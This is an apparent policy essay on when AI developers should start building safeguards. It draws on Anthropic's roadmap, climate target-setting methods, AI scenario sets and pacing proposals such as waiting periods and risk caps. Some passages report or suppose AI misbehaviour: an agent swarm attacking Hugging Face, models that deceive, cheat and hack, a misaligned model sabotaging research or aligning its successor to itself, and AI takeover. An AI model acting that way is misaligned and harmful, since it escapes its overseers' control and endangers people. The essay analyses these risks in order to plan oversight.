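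Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, the old policy set broad standards for future models without defining them or explaining in detail how Anthropic would meet them. The roadmap has concrete near-term goals, so outsiders can judge whether the plans are realistic and how much progress Anthropic has made. They also think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep.

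Their main criticism of the new reporting is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". They would have liked the company to commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. This is a good suggestion, because outsiders could then tell months before a deadline whether the developer was making a serious attempt. With only a date, outsiders may not find out until the deadline passes.

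Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would publish roadmaps and Risk Reports too. They worried that rivals would instead use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent.

### OpenAI's dates for research automation

OpenAI set two dated capability goals, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the second goal, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance both deep learning and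 alignment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability levels, not to either of these dates. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards. That rule would apply in 2027 if the automated researcher came early, or in 2030 if it came late.

The target is still useful for planning safeguards. If OpenAI expects its automated researcher to reach the Critical level in March 2028, work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build has to start by September 2026. Anthropic's roadmap gives dates for the safeguards but only a rough forecast for the capability, so its safety teams know what to finish but not whether the deadline is early enough.

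### When the capability comes first

Suppose a safeguard is due on July 1, 2027, and the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in any month of that year. Even if the engineers finish exactly on time, the capability has a 50 percent chance of arriving first. If it does, the developer can continue its work and truthfully report that it is on schedule.

Anthropic came close to this situation in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the policy counts doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.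 It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR considered it plausible that models had already crossed in July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this.

On November 10, the target date for the central records and the automated investigations was 52 days away, and the date for the broad security goal was more than seven months away. The records are especially important because Anthropic warned in the same filing that, as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it may lose sight of some processes, which people could then find hard to understand and control. Anthropic had not missed any of these deadlines. It could argue that it had finished most of what it expected to have done by this point, since the moonshot projects, the jailbreak finder and the first policy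 proposals were complete.

thezvi doubts that the planned safeguards would be enough even if they were all ready. They protect against theft, misuse and bad behaviour that a model already shows. In thezvi's view, the central danger of automated research is that capabilities grow very quickly and a model outsmarts the people in charge of it, and none of these measures deals with that. Anthropic's newest policy goal comes closer, because it treats the speed of development as a possible risk in itself. Amodei outlined legislation on pacing and embedded evaluators on November 30, before either of the two open policy goals was due.

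A developer can revise dated goals when capabilities grow faster than it expected. Anthropic changes its roadmap often, but none of the updates up to October 19 made a target date earlier. In May it decided to accelerate the broad security goal and moved resources to it, but left the date at July 1, 2027. A developer also has to notice in time that it needs to revise a goal. In a filing on November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. And an earlier deadline doesn't shorten the work. If a safeguard needs two more months, moving its deadline up from January to November only ensures that the developer misses it.

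The developer can delay its next model instead. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow more time for safety work. The delay let it move more people to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The roadmap's dated goals did not require any of these steps.

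## Targets set against several scenarios

Anthropic based its roadmap dates on one rough forecast. Companies have long used many scenarios to set targets for greenhouse gas emissions, so climate plans are the best example of how to use scenarios to turn a distant limit into a date that one company can work towards.

### From a temperature limit to a company's target

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity, writes standards that companies use to set emissions targets. It starts from the goal of a 50 percent chance of limiting global warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

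Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so warming depends mostly on how much people have emitted in total. Scientists can therefore turn this temperature limit into a carbon budget, which is the total that the world can still emit.

The budget has no timetable, so SBTi also needs an emissions pathway, which gives the level of emissions year by year. SBTi's draft *Cross-Sector Pathway Documentation* (2025) explains how it builds the pathway most of its companies use. SBTi started with 1,202 scenarios from the database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It kept the 97 that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, then removed any that broke its other rules, for example by relying on more bioenergy than the world can sustainably produce. It added one scenario from outside the database, adjusted the set to match actual emissions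 in 2022, and combined the results. On the final pathway, emissions from energy and industry fall by 45 percent between 2020 and 2030, and by 89 percent by 2050. The pathway stays within the budget only if people also remove roughly 8 to 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2050.

The last step is to apply the pathway to a company. In the simplest method, every company cuts its emissions at the pathway's average rate. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 would cut 4,500 tonnes a year and reach 55,000 tonnes in 2030, emitting 775,000 tonnes over the decade. If it made no cuts until 2025, it would have emitted 500,000 tonnes of that total by then. To stay within the same total, it would have to cut 18,000 tonnes a year, four times the original rate, and reach 10,000 tonnes in 2030.

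SBTi keeps revising these rules. *SBTi updates target-setting method to reflect new net-zero standard* (green.earth) reports a change to the method for near-term targets. In a further draft, SBTi (2026) proposes that companies cut emissions from their own general operations in a straight line to zero by 2050.

### Working backwards from the end state

This way of planning is called backcasting. The planner starts from an end state that has to hold by some date and works out what must be in place at each earlier point, whereas a forecaster starts from the present and works out where current trends lead.

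SBTi's draft includes a method that clearly shows how to work backward from a target. A company lists its polluting assets and plans to close each one by the end of its technical life, the year the company must reach net zero, or a milestone that SBTi sets for that kind of asset, whichever comes first. Suppose a power station could run until 2052, the company's net-zero year is 2050, and the milestone is 2040. The station has to close by 2040. If a replacement takes five years to build, the company has to order it by 2035, even though replacing the old station won't seem urgent then.

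SBTi introduced this method because emissions from large assets fall in steps, when a company replaces a furnace or closes a plant. AI safeguards also tend to take effect in steps. For example, a developer gets little benefit from an isolated network until it has moved the sensitive work there.

### What a single pathway hides

SBTi's single figure of 45 percent summarizes a range of scenarios. Some cut emissions early, while others cut more slowly and rely on removing more carbon dioxide later. The figure also changes with the evidence, and was 42 percent in SBTi's previous version. The median year in which the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide moved from about 2051 to 2055 between the scenario databases behind the two versions, mostly because scientists had raised their estimates of past emissions.

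EPRI, a nonprofit research organisation, is developing an alternative called SMARTargets, initially for electricity and gas utilities. It asked nine outside experts to review a draft. In EPRI's *SMARTargets Methodology Independent Scientific Peer Review Comments and SMARTargets' Science Team Responses* (2025), David Victor of the University of California San Diego writes that "the 'science' doesn't say a single pathway", and that realistic pathways must allow for many contingencies. EPRI therefore has utilities examine an aspirational target in line with the Paris Agreement, the outside conditions that would make it achievable, and the targets they could set if those conditions are not met. Utilities also analyse the risks that the shift to low-carbon energy poses to them.

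One reviewer worried that setting targets against several scenarios would bias companies towards weaker targets. EPRI replied that the reviewer had read only the scientific background document, and that the method dealt with many of the concerns. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that chooses among scenarios can pick a convenient one, whereas outsiders can easily compare it with a single benchmark. The reviewer also asked EPRI to make clear that uncertainty is not necessarily a reason for less ambition. In AI safety planning, uncertainty about dates is usually a reason to start sooner.

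### What carries over to AI

A safety planner can copy the backward reasoning, the published rules for choosing scenarios, and the habit of revising the numbers when evidence changes, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the carbon budget. Planners can add up training compute, and a regulator could ration it, but nobody knows how much harm a given amount leads to. The harm from a single model also depends on who has its weights.

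The end state therefore has to be a risk limit or a required safeguard. A risk limit could be that the chance of anyone stealing the weights of a model that can run cyberattacks on its own stays below one in a thousand per year. The planner would then have to work out which security measures achieve that, with little data to go on. A required safeguard avoids this calculation. Engineers can plan backwards from a statement such as "When our models can fully automate AI research, a state-backed team will be unlikely to be able to steal them." But someone still has to judge whether the safeguard is good enough, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody writes that limit down.

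Another difference is that climate planners work back from a fixed year such as 2050, whereas AI developers have to work back from a date that nobody knows. A company that plans to halve its emissions controls most of what it is counting. An AI developer controls its safeguards and its own models, but a rival may reach the capability first, or the developer may reach it sooner than anyone expected.

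SBTi uses scenarios to work out what success requires, so it excludes those that miss the temperature limit. An AI planner has to keep the scenarios in which things go badly, because the safeguards are meant for them. Combining the scenarios into one central pathway, as SBTi does, would also be a mistake. If a capability might arrive in 2027 or 2035, a safeguard planned for the midpoint, 2031, would be four years late in the earlier case.

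### Scenario sets made for AI

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four ways AI could develop. It draws on published research, interviews with experts, and trends up to October 2025. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves in areas such as language, problem solving, creativity and robotics. To make the scenarios concrete, the paper also gives each one an assumption about the time horizon. Bengio and colleagues used the same scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* and compared each with an older technology.

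| Scenario | Time horizon | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the length observed in 2025 | Do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
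| Progress continues | Doubling time stays constant | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The timing of the fastest scenario depends heavily on its assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues describe as relatively arbitrary. The scenario's capabilities would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30 percent, in 2034 if it were 3 percent, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

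Hobbs and colleagues stop the curves at tasks of one month, because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that length. Their cut-off is 43,830 minutes, the full length of a calendar month, including nights. That is about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. At a seven-month doubling time, the curves reach a month of full-time work more than a year before they reach a calendar month, so anyone who uses them to date a capability should check which kind of month they mean.

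Software time horizons have already grown faster than the OECD paper's scenarios assumed. The longest horizon in the paper was 217 minutes, so the stall scenario would level off at about seven hours. The continuing and accelerating scenarios imply roughly seven hours for February 2026, the month the paper appeared. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours, above both the stall scenario's ceiling and the fastest scenario's projection. A planner who took the four scenarios as the full range of possibilities would have underestimated progress on this measure. This doesn't prove that the fastest scenario is under way, since it also requires abilities that software tasks don't test, such as learning on the job.

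In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues review existing forecasts rather than build a new set of dated futures. They sort the disagreement into a few stylised positions, which differ on whether current methods can reach general intelligence, how quickly new capabilities change the economy, and how much AI will speed up AI research. They want planners to treat forecasts the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for because it is plausible and would matter enormously, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy, because officials cannot tell from a bare probability which action would help. They mostly assume that AI keeps improving and do not develop a stagnation scenario in detail.

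The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) varies six things: capability, who has access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. For the original 2023 version, officials took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most informative. The 2026 version has five rewritten scenarios, from "Slow Burn", in which AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and have hidden goals.

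Two of these scenarios show why a plan that varies only capability can go wrong. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. But security scores 4 in "Slow Burn" and 2 in "Open Frontier", because in "Open Frontier" models whose weights anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and criminals use them widely. A developer there could protect its own models perfectly and still prevent little of the harm. Safeguards outside the developer, such as better defenses at hospitals and banks, would help more.

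The Government Office for Science also has no scenario in which progress stops. Even in "Slow Burn", progress slows only after 2028, and the lowest capability score still describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The OECD paper, whose evidence collection ended eight months earlier, still treated a plateau as plausible.

None of these exercises produces targets. The OECD and UK papers deliberately omit probabilities, and neither names a safeguard that must be ready by a given date. The UK scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy by imagining it in each future. Sarma and colleagues come closest to a plan, with criteria for choosing what to do now and signs to watch for. To get a date from any of them, a planner has to add a dangerous capability level, a lead time, and an acceptable chance of being late.

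### The latest start date

The calculation has three steps:

- Choose an acceptable chance of being late, p.
- Find the date by which the capability has only that chance of having arrived.
- Subtract the lead time, L.

If q(p) is the date from the second step, then

latest start date = q(p) − L.

If work starts one lead time before the date q(p), the safeguard is ready on q(p), and the chance that the capability has already arrived is p. With p at 10 percent, the planner uses the early tail of the forecast and can ignore the argument over whether the median is 2029 or 2032. If the lead time is also uncertain, the planner should estimate the distribution of the arrival date minus the lead time and start work at its p quantile. Subtracting an average lead time leaves too little room for projects that overrun.

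SBTi's climate pathway allows a 50 percent chance of missing the temperature limit. A developer that copied this number would plan for the median arrival date and be late half the time. The right value depends on the cost of each kind of error. If every month of being early costs E and every month of being late costs C, the expected cost is lowest when

p = E / (E + C).

If a month without the safeguard is nine times as bad as a month of having it before it is needed, p is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, p is 1 percent. The formula is useful in weighing the advice to plan for short timelines. Sarma and colleagues give that advice for safety measures, but they also set out the case against it, which is that fear of being unprepared can justify almost any precaution, and precautions have drawbacks, such as lost research and rules that only large companies can afford to follow. To use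 the formula, both sides have to say how much worse being late is than being early, although this doesn't settle the matter.

In this example, a safeguard must be ready when models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that from 16 hours in April 2026 requires a tenfold increase, or log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings. The table uses three doubling times: METR's January estimate of 89 days, the four months that several later estimates suggest, and 207 days, which is close to the long-run rate in the OECD paper. All dates are approximate.

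| Doubling time | Models reach 160 hours | Latest start with a 12-month lead time | Latest start if the true April horizon was 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2027 | August 2026 |

By December 2026, two of the three start dates in the third column had passed. At the fastest rate, engineers would have had to start three months before the 16-hour measurement.

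The 16 hours is also a lower bound, at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure, so the real dates may be earlier. The last column assumes the true figure was twice as high, which makes every date earlier by one doubling time. All three of those dates had passed by December.

To choose among the rows, the planner needs probabilities. Suppose they give the fast and slow rates a 25 percent chance each and the middle one 50 percent. If they accept a 10 percent chance of being late, they have to be ready by January 2027, because waiting until May would raise that chance to 25 percent. If they accept 30 percent, May is early enough. They can wait until February 2028 only if they accept a 75 percent chance of being late. The weights are guesses, but a planner who accepts a 10 percent chance would keep the January deadline unless they cut the weight on the fast rate from 25 percent to 10 percent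 or less.

The safeguard is still useful even if its start date has passed. If work began in December 2026 and took a year, the safeguard would be eleven months late at the fastest rate, seven months late at the middle one and two months early at the slowest. The developer can try to shorten the work by adding engineers, or begin with the parts that protect most. If that isn't enough, it can hold back the capability until the safeguard is ready.

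### Signposts

A signpost is an observation that is much more likely in one scenario than in the others, so it helps planners tell which scenario they are in. The time horizon is the obvious choice here, but METR does not consider its measurements reliable above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in April, models would reach about 41 hours by early August at the fastest rate, 32 hours at the middle rate and 24 hours at the slowest. These figures are far enough apart to distinguish the scenarios if evaluators could measure them.

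Planners therefore need several weaker signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas to watch and link most of them to a question that divides forecasters:

- reasoning on problems unlike the training data, which bears on whether current methods are sufficient;
- the share of AI research that AI systems do, which bears on whether progress will accelerate;
- productivity in the wider economy, which bears on how fast capability turns into economic change;
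- spending on training and whether it still buys better models, which bears on whether scaling is running out;
- performance on tasks that matter for national security, such as hacking, which bears on whether models can act on what they know.

Research automation is probably the most useful signpost for planning safeguards, because it can change the doubling time itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems largely automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption of a long timeline. Developers can measure this share much better than outsiders can, but each has reasons not to publish it, since competitors could learn from it and regulators might react to it. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that developers agree on common measures, perhaps with a government's help. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated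 research was one such signpost, and it pointed towards the faster scenarios.

The reasoning tests show how quickly an indicator can become outdated. In their table of indicators, Sarma and colleagues use the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as an example of a task on which the best models remain well below experts, but elsewhere in the report they say that one of Google's models scored roughly 85 percent in February 2026. They also note that leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years. For short timelines, they recommend tracking many indicators in real time, an approach closer to financial trading than to annual reviews.

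Signposts can come too late to guide when work should start. In the worked example, the three rates would have produced clearly different results by August 2026, but the start dates for the two faster ones had passed by then. A planner who waits for the signpost before starting is in effect betting on the slowest scenario. When lead times are long, it's better to start as if progress will be fast and use signposts to decide whether to slow down or cancel. The developer loses some money if it cancels, but waiting could lose months that it can't recover.

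### Safeguards worth starting in every scenario

Some safeguards are worth having in every scenario, so developers can start on them without knowing which scenario will come true. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They also recommend that developers invest in safety research and evaluation. These measures don't depend on a particular AI design, so they would still be useful if progress came from a different kind of AI.

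The stall scenario is a good test of whether a safeguard belongs on this list. Monitoring agents would still be worthwhile if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Even in "Slow Burn", the gentlest of the UK futures, agents unexpectedly delete emails and documents and are hijacked by attackers. Protecting model weights would also still be worthwhile, because developers already have models, such as OpenAI's Astra, that could do serious damage if stolen. As AI becomes more capable, more safeguards meet this test, and the decision to build them depends less on forecasts.

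Other safeguards are worth adopting only if progress is fast. Moving a whole company's research onto networks cut off from the internet would slow everyone down and would be hard to justify if models stayed at their present level. A developer can still do the cheap early work in every scenario by designing the network, estimating its cost and building a prototype, as Anthropic has done. This shortens the remaining lead time, so the developer can wait longer before committing to the rest.

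A developer that started only the safeguards useful in every scenario would be badly prepared for the fastest one. It would have good tests and capable staff, but it might lack the extreme security that fully automated research requires, because that security is expensive and slow to build. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend may not be finished in time. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be finished quickly.

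## Limits on when a capability may arrive

When a safeguard will be late, a developer can delay the capability. Supporters of pacing want developers to do this when adding engineers no longer speeds up the safeguard, and many want governments to require it.

The lead time determines how much to slow down. Suppose a safeguard needs another L months, models now have a time horizon of H, and the safeguard must be ready when they reach H*. The doubling time then has to be at least

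D = L / log₂(H*/H).

If time horizons started at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubled every four months, they reached 64 hours in December. If engineers start work then on the safeguard that had to be ready at 160 hours, and need twelve months, they can finish in time only if the doubling time rises to about nine months. Models would still improve, but at a little under half the old rate.

A developer can influence a doubling time only indirectly, by deciding how much compute goes to research, which models help with that research, and when to start a training run. Some pacing proposals limit these inputs, while others limit the risk and let each developer work out how to comply.

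### The case for buying time

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments would still have to decide whether to use these tools. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the US government could already require its companies to pace development, although preparation would make pacing less burdensome and more effective.

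In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

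He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Models can now deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how this happens and test ways to prevent it. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels. The extra time would only postpone the danger if nobody used it to learn how to make models safer.

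Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

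Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives another reason for starting early in the lectures that make up Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. He thinks saving all the delay for the most dangerous period would be a mistake, because it would then be too late to develop these capabilities. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

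### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Amodei turned the second step into a five-principle outline for legislation. The first three principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and the fifth is "pacing the frontier of AI".

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. At the "full" extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. To stay short of that extreme, he proposes a waiting period for each frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, during which the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier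 AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to examine the new model before it helps design the next one.

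Under the fifth principle, authorities could block a model's training or deployment if it reached a given capability threshold without safety and security to match. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the principle in nearly the same way. It would turn the if-then commitment into law. It would delay a capability only when the safeguards were late, whereas the waiting period would apply to every significantly more capable model, however well protected. The second principle would also let authorities block a model, but only after finding that it posed an unacceptable risk.

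OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that their essay has no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also has a plan that sets thresholds in advance and redirects resources if models cross them.

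Anthropic is unilaterally testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

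A waiting period makes researchers use an older model, so its effect depends on how much worse that model is. As with gaps between tests, the newest model's time horizon is 2^(W/D) times that of the newest model allowed in research, where W is the wait and D is the doubling time. The table applies this formula to the three doubling times used earlier. The last row uses a longer lag that the AI Futures Project suggests.

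| Wait | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 1.12 times |
| 60 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |

At the middle rate, a researcher at Anthropic would go without an advantage of about 8 percent for two weeks, which would hardly slow the work. The figures assume smooth progress, and a wait has more effect after a big jump between models. That is also when researchers most need time to study the new model.

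*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of the waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is still much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for, because research continues during the wait with a model that is only slightly behind.

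Häggström's simpler calculation is equally discouraging. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, and developers went through six more generations of models before losing control, the waits would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept any available delay, whatever its rivals do, and preferably stop altogether. Some politicians also want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

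The waiting period is more useful as a framework than as a way to gain a year, because once a law defines which models must wait and what they may not do, an agency can lengthen the wait from 60 days to nine months without a new law. But Amodei's outline is still far from a law. As Tech Trenches points out, the speed limit has no bill text or sponsor, and six weeks earlier the press had obtained a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that draft, the government would have needed a judge's order to halt a model, and could have sought one only if the model posed an immediate threat of causing over $1 billion in losses, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

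### Four ways to pace a developer

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for US regulation and would generally introduce them in order of difficulty. It recommends choosing only one of the second and third options. Its figures are examples. The table combines its proposals with *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper that lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule.

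| Rule | Example | What an auditor has to observe | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Generate training data early and use it after the pause |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | What each block of compute does, and whether the company publishes the safety work | Get training data back from customers |
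| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which model each research task uses | Describe AI research as other work |
| Risk cap | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it | Put pressure on the assessors |

The pause is the easiest limit to enforce, because an auditor only has to look for prohibited work. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, and staff could still make those models more efficient to run.

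Compute floors leave 5 percent of a company's compute for capability research. A company could try to get around them by selling compute to a customer who uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that work for customers was real, and whistleblower protections and harsh penalties would further deter evasion. A government would also measure capabilities and adjust the floors if they were not slowing progress enough.

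The lag is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would often get a model before its developer could use it for research, so people outside the company would have more time to respond to it. The lag has little effect if AI speeds up research only slightly, and a large effect if the speed-up is dramatic. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might therefore accept it, just as a sceptic can accept an if-then commitment.

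The risk cap comes closest to the actual aim. A company could earn permission to move faster by making its models safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. If it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it would have to withdraw that model, which would help more than training the next one slowly. Several assessors would examine each company's plans and estimate the risk over a future period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

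The 1 percent figure comes from a hypothetical calculation. The assessors expect AI to take 18 months at full speed to go from an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They think this would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

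These numbers are consistent only if the dangerous period is short. Three companies that each stay at the cap of 1 percent a month reach a combined risk of 40 percent after 17 months. If pacing stretches the period to 30 months, the combined risk at the cap reaches 59 percent. A monthly cap can therefore allow more total risk when it slows development, unless the monthly risk falls well below the cap for much of the period.

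Even the lower figure, 1 percent, is very high for a regulated industry. The US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the outcome could include human extinction. The AI Futures Project acknowledges how high a 1 percent risk is, but thinks even that may be very difficult to achieve.

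### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Pacing proposals usually limit both risk and delay, because a country that slows down too much could lose its lead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that risk will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's capabilities stopped improving.

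Gan measures danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 per month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.386.

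Part of the risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this part grows with every month of use. The rest comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Under these assumptions, slowing down without learning anything increases the total risk, because the steps are as risky as before and there are more months in which a model could go wrong.

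The developer has an amount of compute K, which doubles every six months. It gives a share x to capability research and a share s to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the AI that outperforms top experts. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

In Gan's main scenario, ε is ½, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. AI's contribution to its own development, φ(F), grows tenfold over the period. At full speed, half of compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

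Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ(F) × y(s).

Here y(s) rises with the share of compute used for safety research and equals 1 at the usual 5 percent. The profile σ(F) allows research to be more or less fruitful at different capability levels, though Gan's scenario keeps it constant. The number a is the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. Gan defines S so that the hazard at a given capability and pace is proportional to e^(−S), which means the hazard halves each time S grows by ln 2, or about 0.69.

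Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve it about 5.8 times (log₂ 57) to get below the ceiling. If the developer puts all its compute into safety research and the parameter a has the value that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus 12 months of delay.

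Safety research could therefore be somewhat less productive than the fitted value. Below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of that value, no rule lets the developer keep both promises. At exactly 0.57, the developer would have to spend all 30 months on safety research alone and would never develop the final model, so a workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity.

### Learning first, then replaying development

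Under Gan's plan, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Suppose it starts development a year late, when its compute has quadrupled. An eighth of the new total equals half of the old one, so the developer can spend that smaller share on capability research and reach every milestone exactly 12 months late. The rest is free for safety research or customers.

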